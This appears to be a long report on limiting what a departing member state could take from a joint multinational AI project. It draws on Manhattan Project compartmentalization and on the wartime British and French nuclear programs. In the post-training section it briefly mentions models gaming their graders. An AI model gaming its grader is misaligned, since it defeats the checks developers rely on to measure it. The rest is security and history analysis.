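# Compartmentalizing knowledge in a joint AI project to limit what departing members take

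## What a joint AI project knows and how a departing member could take it

In a joint AI project, several states together fund, staff and govern the development of frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day. No such project exists yet, but if one is set up, any member might later withdraw, or be suspended or expelled by the others. Its staff and government would then no longer share the project's aims or rules, but the staff would still know what they had learned there. One safeguard is compartmentalization, in which the project divides its knowledge into parts and gives each person only the parts their work requires. Under this need-to-know rule, a security clearance alone does not give access. Whether an AI project should adopt the rule depends on how much leakage it would prevent and how much it would slow research, hinder safety review and reduce trust among the members.

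Interest in joint projects comes largely from middle powers, which have substantial economies but cannot reach the AI frontier alone. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), five American companies will together spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI, and no coalition of middle powers could match that spending. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that mid-sized economies could probably still train competitive models if they pooled their existing and planned computing capacity. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern AI.

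### How a frontier model is made, and what each stage leaves behind

Engineers first gather text, code and images from the web and licensed archives, then discard much of it as duplicate, spam or junk. They also decide what proportions of code, mathematics and ordinary prose to train on. This produces a cleaned dataset, far too large for anyone to remember, and a set of choices about filtering and proportions that might fit on a few pages.

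Pretraining turns the data into a model. A neural network's weights begin as a very long list of random numbers. The training program feeds the network a stretch of text, the network predicts the next fragment, and the program adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. This is repeated over trillions of fragments. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 arithmetic operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. If one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 30,000 chips would need a little over three months for a run of that size. Few developers can afford to get such a run wrong, so teams test designs on small models first and keep the ones that still perform better as the models grow. Pretraining therefore produces the weights, the code that kept thousands of chips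 working in step, and a long record of trials, including the failures.

A pretrained network continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions or finish a long task. Engineers train it further on worked examples and then use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader such as a test suite for code or an answer key for mathematics scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This stage produces tasks, graders and simulated workplaces, along with hard-won knowledge of how to stop a model from gaming its grader. Developers call everything after pretraining "post-training", and according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements increasingly come from it. A departing team that knew only how to pretrain would lack a growing share of the knowledge needed to make a good model.

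Evaluation comes next, though in practice it runs alongside training. Staff test what the model can do, including whether it could help with a cyberattack. The test sets and results are worth taking because they show where the model is weak and which safeguards fail. In the last stage, serving, the developer runs the finished model for its users, with software that splits the weights across many chips and handles many requests at once. This stage produces that software and logs of use. It also creates more copies of the weights, since every data center that runs the model must hold them in some form.

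RAND's *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024) describes a model's weights as "numeric variables that encode the core intelligence of an AI". Together with the code that runs them, they make a working model. One trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive but is far too much for anyone to memorize. Whoever takes them can use the model at once, without paying to train it.

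The recipe is everything a developer needs to train a comparable model: the architecture, the data mix, the order of the training stages, the settings and the infrastructure methods. It is spread across code, documents and people. Part of it is algorithmic insights, which are techniques or design know-how that materially improve AI systems and are often short enough to remember. For example, DeepMind researchers published a finding in 2022 that an engineer could pass on in a phone call. They found that, for a fixed budget of computation, most large models of the time were too big for the amount of text they were trained on, and that about twenty fragments of text per weight was a better ratio.

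Developers now publish fewer of their algorithmic findings. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), an agenda of research questions, attributes this to commercial interest. It warns that algorithmic secrets could let others train powerful models with fewer resources, and says that securing them is probably more neglected than securing model weights. It is hard to decide which secrets deserve protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) doesn't list them, but offers a framework in which an organization weighs each insight's value and potential for misuse against the cost of guarding it. Some of the measures it describes might need government support and years of preparation, so a joint project that waited until a member gave notice would start on them too late.

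### Two designs and their answers to defection

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a US-led project and includes a draft treaty in plain English. It defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Their stated aim is to develop advanced AI for the benefit of all humanity while preventing destructive or destabilizing uses. Forethought also wants the project to hold at least a short monopoly, so that it can slow down, and wants no single country to control the result.

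Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a joint project modeled on Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States would run the project from day to day, and the other members would have meaningful influence over a small number of decisions. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. One or more AI companies would do the development under contract.

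Forethought's design guards against defection by the United States, which would host half of the computing capacity and might seize full control of the data centers once AGI existed. Leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centers. The weights would also be encrypted, if that proves feasible, with a part going to each of the nine founding members, and six would have to agree to decrypt them. These measures protect machines and files, but engineers at the contracted companies would still know how to train another model.

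The draft treaty has no withdrawal clause, and Forethought doesn't specify how the project would divide knowledge among its staff. It acknowledges that involving more actors could make information security harder than in a purely American project. The closest the treaty comes to an exit rule is its restrictions on trade. Members may buy frontier chips, while a non-member that tries to train a model above 10^27 operations without permission loses its good standing and, with it, all AI-related trade. By that logic, a state that left would keep what it had learned but struggle to find the hardware to use it. Forethought presents all this as work in progress and expects many specifics to be wrong.

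*The Moonshot* (Anton Leicht, 2026) plans for a coalition without the United States. Leicht wrote it in June 2026, just after the US government had used export controls to force the shutdown of Fable 5, in his view the leading frontier model at the time. He argues that if frontier AI is as important as it seems, and Washington as volatile as it seems, a country that wants to stay sovereign needs a share in a frontier system of its own. The likely founders are the EU, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea would have a standing invitation, but Leicht doubts that they would reliably join, because they have ties to Washington and need security guarantees. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he estimated that the project would cost about $500 billion over four years and need something like three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, and said he does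 not expect it to happen.

In his essay, Leicht lists defection among the main risks. The United States could offer one close ally large data-center investments and a broad exemption from export controls, and he asks whether anyone could count on that ally to refuse. He proposes committing most of the funding, talent and infrastructure access in advance. In the interview, he says members would pay in on day one and not get the money back under any scenario, so "they can't defect." That may hold for money, but it is harder to see how a government commits talent in advance, since an engineer can resign and go home.

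The interview also describes how the project would run, again without any rule about who inside it may know what. A company-like lab would copy the structure of existing frontier labs, and each government would deal with it through a designated "czar" who translates between political and technical language. The lab would pay very good engineers from other labs a lot of money to join, in large part for the knowledge they would bring with them. If a coalition can start a frontier lab this way, a former member could use the same hiring method to start its own.

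### Three routes out

The most obvious route is through staff members' memories. When a member state leaves, its national contingent (all the staff it has in the project) may go home together. They take the algorithmic insights they worked on, a sense of which trials failed, and tacit knowledge, which is skill gained through practice that they cannot fully write down. They cannot take the weights or the dataset this way. Compartmentalization affects this route more directly than any other because it limits what staff learn in the first place.

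Someone with access can also copy files, including code, documents, datasets and weights. A single copy of the weights is worth more than years of anyone's recollection, at least until better models appear. A departing state may already hold some copies legitimately. Forethought proposes spreading data centers across the founding members' territory. Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, and considers two ways of giving members access to the finished model. Users could send their queries to a central service, or the partnership could transfer the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country, which inspectors would have to monitor for copying. Under the second option, a member that leaves already has the weights on its territory. Need-to-know rules protect files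 only in part, by limiting how many people have an account from which to copy them, so the project also needs encryption and control of the hardware.

The remaining route is to copy the model's abilities from its outputs. Members will expect to use the model they paid for, and before exit a government, its companies and its universities could store millions of its answers. They could then train a new model on those answers, a technique called distillation, without seeing the original model's weights or the recipe. Leicht describes distillation as one way "fast followers" can keep up with the leading labs, but adds that it works only while the leading model remains available to them. Dividing knowledge among the staff does not prevent distillation. The project could cap the number of queries or watch for bulk collection, though each restriction would reduce the access that members joined to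 get.

A departing state could use all three at once. Stored answers are more useful to a team that remembers how the project ran its reinforcement learning, and stolen code is more useful to the people who wrote it.

### Why exit differs from espionage

Most thinking about secrecy in AI labs concerns theft. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends rigorous need-to-know as part of personnel security, alongside intelligence on how foreign states target lab employees. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a special division prepare a response to the theft of model weights. Belfield notes that allies in his partnership "could always withdraw", but his security concern is that adversaries might steal the AI systems or the "technical insights" behind them. He says such concerns are haunted by Klaus Fuchs, the German-born physicist with British citizenship who spied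 for the Soviet Union inside the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb.

A spy such as Klaus Fuchs breaks the rules and has to hide it. Spies usually work alone or with a few others, see only what their jobs allow, and risk prison. Vetting and monitoring exist to catch them. When a member state leaves a joint project, there may be nobody to catch, because its whole contingent leaves with knowledge that the project lawfully gave it, and its members can then pool what they know. If a project splits its recipe into ten compartments, a lone spy in one compartment gets a tenth of it. A member state with one engineer in each compartment gets all ten parts, even if every engineer followed the rules while the project lasted.

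A government that plans to leave the project knows this before its partners do. In the months before it gives notice, it can encourage its staff to apply for transfers to teams where it has nobody. The applications would look like ordinary career moves, and a security office that reviews access one person at a time would have no reason to object. To guard against a member's departure, the office would also have to track what each country's staff know collectively.

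## How need-to-know worked in the Manhattan Project and in later US atomic energy law

At its peak the Manhattan Project employed about one American in a thousand, as the philosopher Toby Ord notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). Most of them did not know they were helping to build a bomb, as General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge, intended. He later wrote that people should learn only what their own jobs required, and he called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". The National Counterintelligence Center's official history, *Security and the Manhattan Project*, also quotes his view that the rule made people more efficient by keeping them to their own work and reminding them that the project existed to make a weapon rather than to satisfy their curiosity.

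### Who could know what

The civilian committee that oversaw uranium research from June 1940 required strict compartmentalization before Groves took charge, though mainly in laboratories. The Army extended it to almost everything. Its regulations allowed each person only the classified information their job required. Managers were to put employees in small teams that could neither inspect nor discuss each other's work. Officials broke up the blueprints of the production plants so that no single reader could work out the whole. Suppliers had to make equipment in one place and assemble it in another, and plant managers spread their orders for raw materials over several firms to hide what the materials were for. At one uranium plant in Tennessee, officials gave the workers a plausible but false account of what they were making.

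The Manhattan Project kept much of its knowledge compartmentalized by doing different work at different sites. The Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago worked out how to make plutonium in a reactor, Hanford in Washington State produced it in quantity, Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated the rare uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, and Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bomb. Someone who knew everything about Oak Ridge would still not have known how the bomb worked.

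Within a site, badges showed how much each person could know. Recruits received them after an FBI background check, which could take several weeks. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Security and Secrecy* (2014), construction workers, metallurgical workers and junior engineers generally received red or blue badges and learned only what their tasks required. Senior physicists and engineers wore white badges and generally knew that the goal was an atomic bomb. At the outlying test areas of Los Alamos, guards admitted even white-badge holders only if their name and badge number were on that area's list, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*.

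Groves overruled security officers when he needed someone badly enough. In June 1943 an Army counterintelligence officer reported that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist Groves had chosen to direct Los Alamos, might still have ties to the Communist Party. Groves ordered Oppenheimer cleared the next month anyway, calling him "absolutely essential to the project". He later explained that every security decision, including clearances, had to serve the completion of the bomb, and that speed came first.

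Documents were harder to control than people. The Los Alamos library kept a list of who could read all or part of its secret papers, but scientists forgot to lock papers up, and night patrols confiscated about thirty documents a week. Groves preferred to write little down. In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, he recalled that anything put on paper "became a security hazard".

Contact between sites needed a written agreement. In June 1943 Groves, Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, agreed that Chicago and Los Alamos could exchange only data that would help the work at both places. The agreement listed the permitted subjects and excluded others, including production reactors, military weapons and the timetable of the work. It also named the people who could take part and specified how they could communicate, whether by formal report, secret letter or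 visit. For the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago in person. If a scientist needed something the agreement did not cover, project leaders had to ask Groves or his district engineer for special permission.

High office didn't entitle anyone to know about the project either, and for a while even Congress wasn't told. Groves could keep it that way as long as he could draw on money the War Department already had. When the project needed at least $600 million for the 1945 fiscal year, the Secretary of War and two colleagues had to brief the leaders of the House and then the Senate, who got the money approved without telling most other members what it was for. A joint AI project would have to satisfy several legislatures, and it is hard to imagine all of them voting billions in peacetime on their leaders' word.

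### Why Los Alamos was allowed to talk

The scientists Oppenheimer wanted to recruit had mostly done other war research, and had come away convinced that compartments inside a laboratory did harm. The laboratory's official history, *Manhattan District History, Project Y, The Los Alamos Project* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), explains why they had a case. Bomb design was a research field known only in outline. Physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers would have to solve difficult problems together, many of which they could not foresee until the work was well under way. They also had to have the bomb ready by the time the plants delivered enough nuclear explosive. Need-to-know depends on someone being able to say in advance what each job requires, which nobody at Los Alamos could do.

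Groves at first wanted a military laboratory with the scientists in uniform, but he gave way after many scientists objected strongly. Hawkins and colleagues describe the eventual bargain as freedom inside the laboratory in return for tighter restrictions around it. The Army put Los Alamos on an isolated mesa, surrounded the technical area with a fence nine and a half feet high, and censored the residents' mail from December 1943. For a long time residents could leave the area only in an emergency. In exchange, Oppenheimer took charge of security policy, which guaranteed that no officer would control what one scientist said to another.

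Oppenheimer's memorandum of June 21, 1943 set out the internal rules. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, reads it as a middle way between the total exchange that most of the scientists wanted and Groves's compartments. Anyone could have a document if reading it would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. Group leaders could release particular pieces of information, and division leaders could recommend a cleared person for general access. Oppenheimer set no rules for conversation, but he urged everyone to think before they spoke.

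Groves and Oppenheimer then argued about the colloquium, a technical talk that soon became weekly. Groves complained that it involved too much discussion of the project as a whole. Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale and that such exchanges were essential for solving difficult problems. They compromised by admitting staff scientists but not technicians. Groves still prohibited discussion of engineering details from Chicago and Oak Ridge, and of production schedules, although Los Alamos needed both. The exception therefore let a few hundred people talk freely only about their own part of the project, which was putting the bomb together.

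### What got out

In late 1944 Groves commissioned a thirty-six-volume history of the Manhattan Project. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), reports that the security volume, declassified in 2014, records more than 1,500 investigations of "loose talk" or leaked information since September 1943. Security staff also corrected more than 1,200 violations of the rules for handling classified material and pursued about 100 cases of suspected espionage.

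These totals don't measure how much useful information reached anyone. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidents, and some turned out not to be leaks at all. In 1943, for example, Protestant clergymen in the South alarmed investigators by preaching about the energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235, which they had read about in a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college. A high count may show that security officers were looking hard. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) brought to light a passage in the project's own history that wrongly credits prompt action with keeping any substantial amount of information from spies.

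By then the Soviet Union had a great deal. In 1944 the head of its atomic program noted that his latest batch of intelligence came to about 3,000 pages, and another Soviet estimate after the war put the total at 10,000. Historians often reckon, according to Ord, that this saved the Soviet program one or two years. The sources inside the American sites held quite different jobs:

| Source | Job | What he passed to the Soviet Union, according to Ord |
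|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist at Los Alamos, with the British mission | Detailed documents on the design of the implosion bomb |
| Theodore Hall | Physicist at Los Alamos | A description of the implosion bomb and of how to purify plutonium |
| David Greenglass | Machinist at Los Alamos | Details of the explosive lenses and of the initiator that starts the chain reaction |
| George Koval | Radiation officer at Oak Ridge | Details of initiators, and possibly more |

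Need-to-know did limit what some of these men could give away. Greenglass, a technician, had no place at the colloquium, and what he passed on was close to what he worked on. But the Soviet Union could combine his fragment with what it had from the physicists. Hall and Fuchs did not know about each other, and the Department of Energy notes that Hall's material confirmed and supplemented Fuchs's. Because of the compartments, Moscow needed several sources where one might otherwise have been enough, and it had several. Koval's post suggests that safety work also tends to cut across compartments, since a person who checks radiation has to go where the radioactive material is.

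A case from Chicago is closer to the problem of departing members. After the FBI identified a Soviet agent there in early 1944, the Metallurgical Laboratory dismissed the employees it suspected. One was a reserve officer whom the Army had called up and sent to northern Canada, and he had taken highly classified papers with him. Security officers had the papers seized from his baggage, and the Army transferred him to the Pacific, where he could not pass what he knew to the Soviet Union or the Axis. A joint AI project could ask departing engineers to return files, but it could not send them somewhere remote to keep them from sharing what they knew.

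### Why the compartments did not stop Fuchs

Fuchs, a spy who still comes up in discussions of allied AI projects, joined the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos in August 1944. He worked on implosion, in which a shell of explosives squeezes a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction runs through it. In June 1945 he met his courier, Harry Gold, in Santa Fe and told him what he knew. The National Counterintelligence Center treats that meeting as his first disclosure. But Ord writes that Soviet intelligence had already recruited Fuchs in Britain and that he had sent it British atomic secrets from there, which would mean he was a spy before the Army let him in.

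Vetting was the safeguard that could have caught Fuchs, and it failed. The British government vouched for its own team, and Groves accepted its word. Once Fuchs had clearance, the need-to-know rule entitled him to the information his task required, and his task was to calculate how the implosion bomb would behave. He didn't have to steal from another compartment or ask suspicious questions.

Oppenheimer's open policy probably made Fuchs's work for Moscow somewhat easier, since he could learn about neighboring problems over lunch. If Groves had abolished the colloquium and split the laboratory into cells, Fuchs would have had less of this peripheral information to pass on. But he was one of the people doing the implosion calculations, which required the real design, so stricter rules could have kept the design from him only by keeping him off the work.

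An AI project would have people in the same position, because whoever decides how the data, the architecture and the training stages fit together needs to see all of them. Compartments can reduce the number of such people, but the country each one comes from then matters more.

### From wartime practice to statute

Groves knew that his scientists would go back to their universities after the war and that he could not keep them all quiet. He therefore commissioned a public account from the physicist Henry Smyth, which the government released on August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. It described the basic physics and the production processes but left out implosion. Anyone could now discuss what was in the report, but a scientist who revealed what it omitted risked prosecution. *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, published by the Energy Department's technical information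 office (OSTI), explains that releasing some information would make the rest easier to keep secret. The first edition accidentally included a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission slow or stop the chain reaction. The next edition dropped it, and Soviet readers who compared the two realized from the deletion that the sentence was important.

Congress replaced these improvised arrangements with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave the program to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as data on producing fissionable material and using it to generate power. The category excluded any data the Commission decided was safe to publish.

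In the ordinary US system, information becomes secret when an authorized official classifies it. Because the definition of Restricted Data covers "all" data of the kinds it lists, an idea that falls within it is controlled from the moment someone has it, without any such decision, which is why lawyers call it "born secret". The government reads the law as applying even to people who don't work for it, but that reading has never been fully tested. In 1979 the government obtained an injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, by a journalist who had no clearance. The government dropped the case when similar material appeared elsewhere.

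The Act also changed the basis of clearance. Before anyone could see Restricted Data, the Act required an investigation of their character, associations and loyalty, and a finding by the Commission that giving them access would not endanger the common defense or security. Groves had cleared Oppenheimer in 1943 because the project could not do without him. When a government board reviewed Oppenheimer's clearance in 1954, Groves testified that he would refuse it under the Act, because he interpreted the law as not allowing a person's usefulness to be weighed against the risk.

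A second Atomic Energy Act, passed the same year, opened nuclear power to private companies and allowed more cooperation with allies. It kept Restricted Data and explicitly added weapon design to the definition. It also required the Commission to keep reviewing what it could release, and allowed information mainly about the military use of weapons to be moved into a separate category known as Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name.

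Access today requires both a clearance and a need to know. The Department of Energy, which inherited the Commission's weapons work, grants a Q clearance for the more sensitive Restricted Data and an L clearance for the less sensitive. Weapon design information has further restrictions. The Defense Department uses the category Critical Nuclear Weapon Design Information for material that reveals how an implosion or thermonuclear weapon or its components work. The Energy Department sorts weapon data into numbered Sigma categories. Sigma 15 covers the design of features that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon, Sigma 14 covers ways to defeat those features, and Sigma 20 covers crude improvised devices. An engineer cleared for one of these categories does not automatically get access to the others. These categories are closer than Groves's badges to what an AI project would need, because they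 sort knowledge by the harm it could do rather than by the seniority of the person asking.

### What carries over to AI

A joint AI project could copy many of these procedures. It could write agreements on which teams exchange what, name the people who may do it, and require extra approval for the most dangerous subjects. A legal category like Restricted Data would be harder to create. The 1946 Act could name a few materials and one kind of weapon, but the methods that train a frontier model also train ordinary commercial ones, and researchers outside the project publish on the same subjects every week. Ord counts the fact that a bomb could work among the most important secrets of the war, because it showed governments that the expense would pay off. A joint AI project could not keep the equivalent fact secret, because AI companies already sell working models to the public.

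The setting was also unusually favorable to secrecy. Groves could use wartime censorship and put suspects under military orders. Even so, according to the project's history, as quoted by FAS, the reasons for protecting information were largely patriotism and loyalty to the men at the front. In a joint AI project, staff from a departing state may feel just as patriotic, but their patriotism would be a reason to tell their government what they know.

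Ord thinks that even an AI developer with security as good as that of Los Alamos should expect its key ideas to leak within about two months to two years. He grants that Soviet intelligence had unusual advantages, especially the many Western intellectuals who sympathized with communism, but he guesses that spying will continue to work for those who invest in it.

The difficulty of using the secrets protected the United States after they had leaked. All the scientific work made up only 8% of the Manhattan Project's cost, while separating uranium isotopes made up about 60%. By the end of the war, Britain and the United States controlled some 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore. The Soviet Union was so short of uranium that capturing some in Germany brought forward its first plutonium reactor by about a year. The Soviet Union had detailed drawings of the implosion bomb from 1945 but did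 not test one until 1949.

A state that leaves an AI project would face a similar obstacle in getting computing hardware. If Leicht's estimate of the chips needed is about right, few countries could buy enough alone, especially if their former partners controlled the exports. But the obstacle is lower than it was for the bomb, because chips are commercial goods and many countries already have large numbers of them for other purposes. A departing member might also have one of the project's data centers on its soil, as it would under Forethought's plan, and it could try to rent capacity abroad.

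The hardware barrier also protects the recipe much better than it protects the weights. Every new bomb needs its own plutonium or enriched uranium, so a state that steals a design still faces most of the expense. But a state that left with a copy of the weights could run the model on a small fraction of the chips used to train it.

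## What British, Canadian and French scientists took home from the wartime project

From 1943 the Manhattan Project had British and Canadian partners, who could see only some of its work. In 1946 an American law ended the arrangement, and the visitors went home with what they knew. This is the closest historical case to a member state leaving a joint AI project, though Britain did not choose to leave. British scientists had also brought knowledge of their own. According to Ord, the American program did not consider a fast-neutron uranium bomb for two years, until the British explained that slow neutrons would produce only a fizzle.

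### Who could see what

For most of 1942, Britain and the United States ran separate programs and exchanged results. But the American program had become far larger, and Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, estimated that the United States was doing "ninety percent of the work". *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (2012) presents a letter that James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior figure in wartime research, wrote that December to Vannevar Bush, who ran the civilian side of the work. Conant argued that the Americans no longer really needed the British. He also warned that it would be hard to exchange research fully while restricting development, because the line between them was unclear. In a report to Stimson and others that month, *Present Status and Future Program* (1942), Bush asked for clear instructions on what to share.

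President Roosevelt agreed to give Britain only the information it could use during the war, even if that slowed the American project. Britain retaliated by withholding its own scientists and information, and by early 1943 the Americans had stopped sharing altogether. British officials estimated that building a bomb alone would take about 20,000 workers, half a million tons of steel and up to five years for a plutonium reactor, and they decided to approach the Americans again. Conant was changing his mind too, and by March he thought that James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, and several other British scientists would be useful enough to justify the risk of showing them weapon design.

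In the Quebec Agreement of August 19, 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill promised not to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass information to third parties without each other's consent. A Combined Policy Committee of American, British and Canadian members would oversee the work. In return for access, Britain let the United States set the terms for Britain's postwar industrial and commercial advantages. A State Department memorandum by Arneson, in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, quotes the clause.

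British access varied by site:

- **New York.** Sixteen British experts arrived in December 1943 to advise on gaseous diffusion, which enriches uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers. They offended their hosts by predicting that the American plant would miss its schedule by more than a year, and most of them left in January. A handful stayed or joined later.
- **Berkeley and Oak Ridge.** A mission of 35 had complete access to electromagnetic separation, which enriches uranium with magnets. Its leader, Mark Oliphant, ran the Berkeley laboratory when the American director was away.
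- **Los Alamos.** Groves wanted the British to work as a separate group under Chadwick, but the laboratory soon spread them across most of its divisions. Four of them led groups. Plutonium chemistry and metallurgy remained closed to them.
- **Montreal.** A British-Canadian laboratory, which grew to more than 300 staff, could have data from the research reactors near Chicago and at Oak Ridge, but not from the production reactors at Hanford.

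The sources disagree about how much the Americans agreed to tell the Montreal laboratory about plutonium. Voices of the Manhattan Project describes a decision of April 1944 to exchange everything relevant to a Canadian reactor and to extracting its plutonium. Under the narrower final terms, settled that May, the Americans would not explain plutonium chemistry but would supply uranium that had been through a reactor, so that the British could work out the chemistry themselves.

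### How the freeze stopped work in Montreal

The Montreal laboratory existed partly because American officials did not want its scientists in the United States, and Canada was the compromise. Its core was a reactor team that had fled France for Cambridge with its stock of heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons. Only one of the six senior scientists in the Cambridge group was British, and the French claimed patents on controlling chain reactions. In the Nuclear Museum's *The Manhattan Project*, Spencer Weart says the Americans did not entirely trust the French, some of whom had communist friends.

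The first eight staff reached Montreal at the end of 1942, just as the exchange was breaking down. They needed more heavy water to build a reactor. A plant in British Columbia made it, but the United States had contracted for the output and didn't release any. Britain refused to let the laboratory's director, Hans von Halban, go to New York to discuss heavy water with American physicists. By June 1943 work had stopped, more because the United States controlled the heavy water than because it kept secrets from the laboratory, and the Canadian government proposed canceling the project.

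The Americans also lost some of the help the British could have given. By the time British specialists saw the design of the gaseous diffusion plant, the contractors were on tight schedules and could no longer make the larger changes the British suggested. The British reached Los Alamos early enough to make a real difference. James Tuck proposed the explosive lenses that shaped the implosion, and Hans Bethe, who headed the Theoretical Division, called the British contribution to its work "absolutely essential". Groves thought British help was "helpful but not vital", but even by his account there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima without active British interest.

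### What Britain could rebuild

Roosevelt agreed with Churchill in September 1944 to continue cooperation after the war, but he died the following April, and the agreement did not bind his successor. When the British raised it that June, American officials could not find their copy, which was apparently misfiled among naval papers. In April 1946 President Truman told London that he had no obligation to help Britain build an atomic plant. The Atomic Energy Act followed in August. Brown notes that the bill originally offered some prospect of international exchange, but that the final law made communicating Restricted Data punishable by death. British scientists still in the United States lost access to papers they had written days before.

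On January 8, 1947, a small committee of British ministers decided to build a bomb. The government had already chosen plutonium over enriched uranium. Staff who had remained in Britain during the war preferred uranium, which they had studied for years. Those who had worked in the United States argued for plutonium because it was the more efficient explosive, although they did not know how to design the reactors or extract the metal. The government chose plutonium, the route on which the Americans had told Britain least, because a reactor and its separation plant were cheaper than an enrichment plant of equal output.

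| Subject | British access during the war | British result |
|---|---|---|
| Implosion bomb design | Open at Los Alamos | Close copy of the Nagasaki bomb; first explosive lenses delivered in 1952 |
| Research reactors | Mostly open, through Montreal | First reactors running in August 1947 and July 1948 |
| Production reactors | Closed | Two reactors running in October 1950 and June 1951, with output below plan |
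| Plutonium chemistry | Closed, but with samples | Own process; separation plant received its first irradiated fuel in February 1952 |
| Plutonium metallurgy | Closed | First billet cast in March 1952, too impure for a bomb |
| Gaseous diffusion | Open from late 1943 | Production from 1953; highly enriched uranium from 1954 |

William Penney, a mathematician who had joined Los Alamos in 1944, took charge of the bomb itself. Several of his colleagues had also worked at Los Alamos, and they kept as close as they could to the design they knew, replacing one of the explosives in the lenses with a British product.

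The reactor engineers had a harder time. Their second reactor, designed by British staff at Montreal, resembled the air-cooled one at Oak Ridge, and they had been able to use Oak Ridge's data. But when they began work on the two production reactors at Windscale, on the northwest coast of England, they did not know how to allow for the way neutrons slowly distort a reactor's graphite, which had caused trouble at Hanford. They learned how only when the American physicist Walter Zinn visited in 1948, and they had to change the layout of graphite blocks that workers were already machining. Errors in the original design calculations also left the reactors short of their expected output. Windscale's staff had to take extraordinary measures to give Penney enough plutonium for one bomb by August 1952, and there was enough only because an improved bomb design needed 15% less.

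Secrecy about plutonium chemistry achieved little. The Montreal team dissolved an irradiated American fuel rod in acid and extracted 20 milligrams of plutonium with a solvent. Their process also left the uranium easier to recover than the Hanford process did. Canada later supplied more irradiated rods from its own reactor, and Britain finished a full-scale plant on schedule in April 1951. The plant exceeded its production targets for twelve years.

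The first plutonium billet was impure, and producing a usable metal took further work at two sites. Britain exploded its first atomic bomb on October 3, 1952, aboard a ship off the Monte Bello Islands in northwestern Australia.

### What went back to France

The French had much less access, except for Bertrand Goldschmidt, a chemist from Marie Curie's Radium Institute in Paris. He arrived at the Chicago laboratory in July 1942, before the freeze, as a representative of the British team, and stayed almost four months. He recalled in the IAEA Bulletin that the laboratory's head, Arthur Compton, told him all doors would be open to him, then asked him to restrict his own work voluntarily to one area. According to the Nuclear Museum, he worked with Glenn Seaborg, whose team had first isolated plutonium, and was the only Frenchman to work on the project in the United States. By the time the Americans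 closed plutonium chemistry to their allies, Goldschmidt had learned some of it and taken that knowledge to Montreal.

In 1944 Groves wanted scientists who weren't British subjects out of the Montreal laboratory, but several French scientists stayed because they were needed for the work. One of them, Lew Kowarski, took charge of Canada's first reactor. Their loyalties became a practical problem after the liberation of Paris that August. In November Halban visited the city and met Frédéric Joliot-Curie, his former chief and the leading French nuclear physicist. Halban insisted that he had discussed patents and had not given away secrets, but the authorities barred him from working or from leaving North America for a year. John Cockcroft, who had replaced Halban as director, wanted to keep Goldschmidt longer, but Groves insisted that Goldschmidt leave. By January 1946 all the French scientists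 had left.

That gave France an experienced staff for its new atomic energy commission. According to the Nuclear Museum, Jules Guéron, another Montreal chemist, headed the commission's chemistry unit. Goldschmidt became known as the father of the French bomb. Matthieu Lavallée, who co-wrote a book on Montreal's part in the Manhattan Project, said in University Affairs' *Rediscovering a secret science lab* that many British and French researchers from the laboratory went on to important roles in civilian and military programs at home.

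France did not test a bomb until 1960, more than seven years after Britain. Compartmentalization may partly explain the delay, since the French had come home with reactor and plutonium knowledge but nobody who had designed a weapon at Los Alamos. The dates can't prove this, because they also reflect when each government decided it wanted a bomb and how much it was prepared to spend. Those decisions mattered a great deal in Canada, which had the Montreal laboratory's staff and, from July 1947, the most powerful research reactor in the world, but never built a bomb. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission reports that the Chalk River laboratories extracted plutonium until 1954 while concentrating on medical and industrial uses.

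### Whether secrecy or money explains the delay

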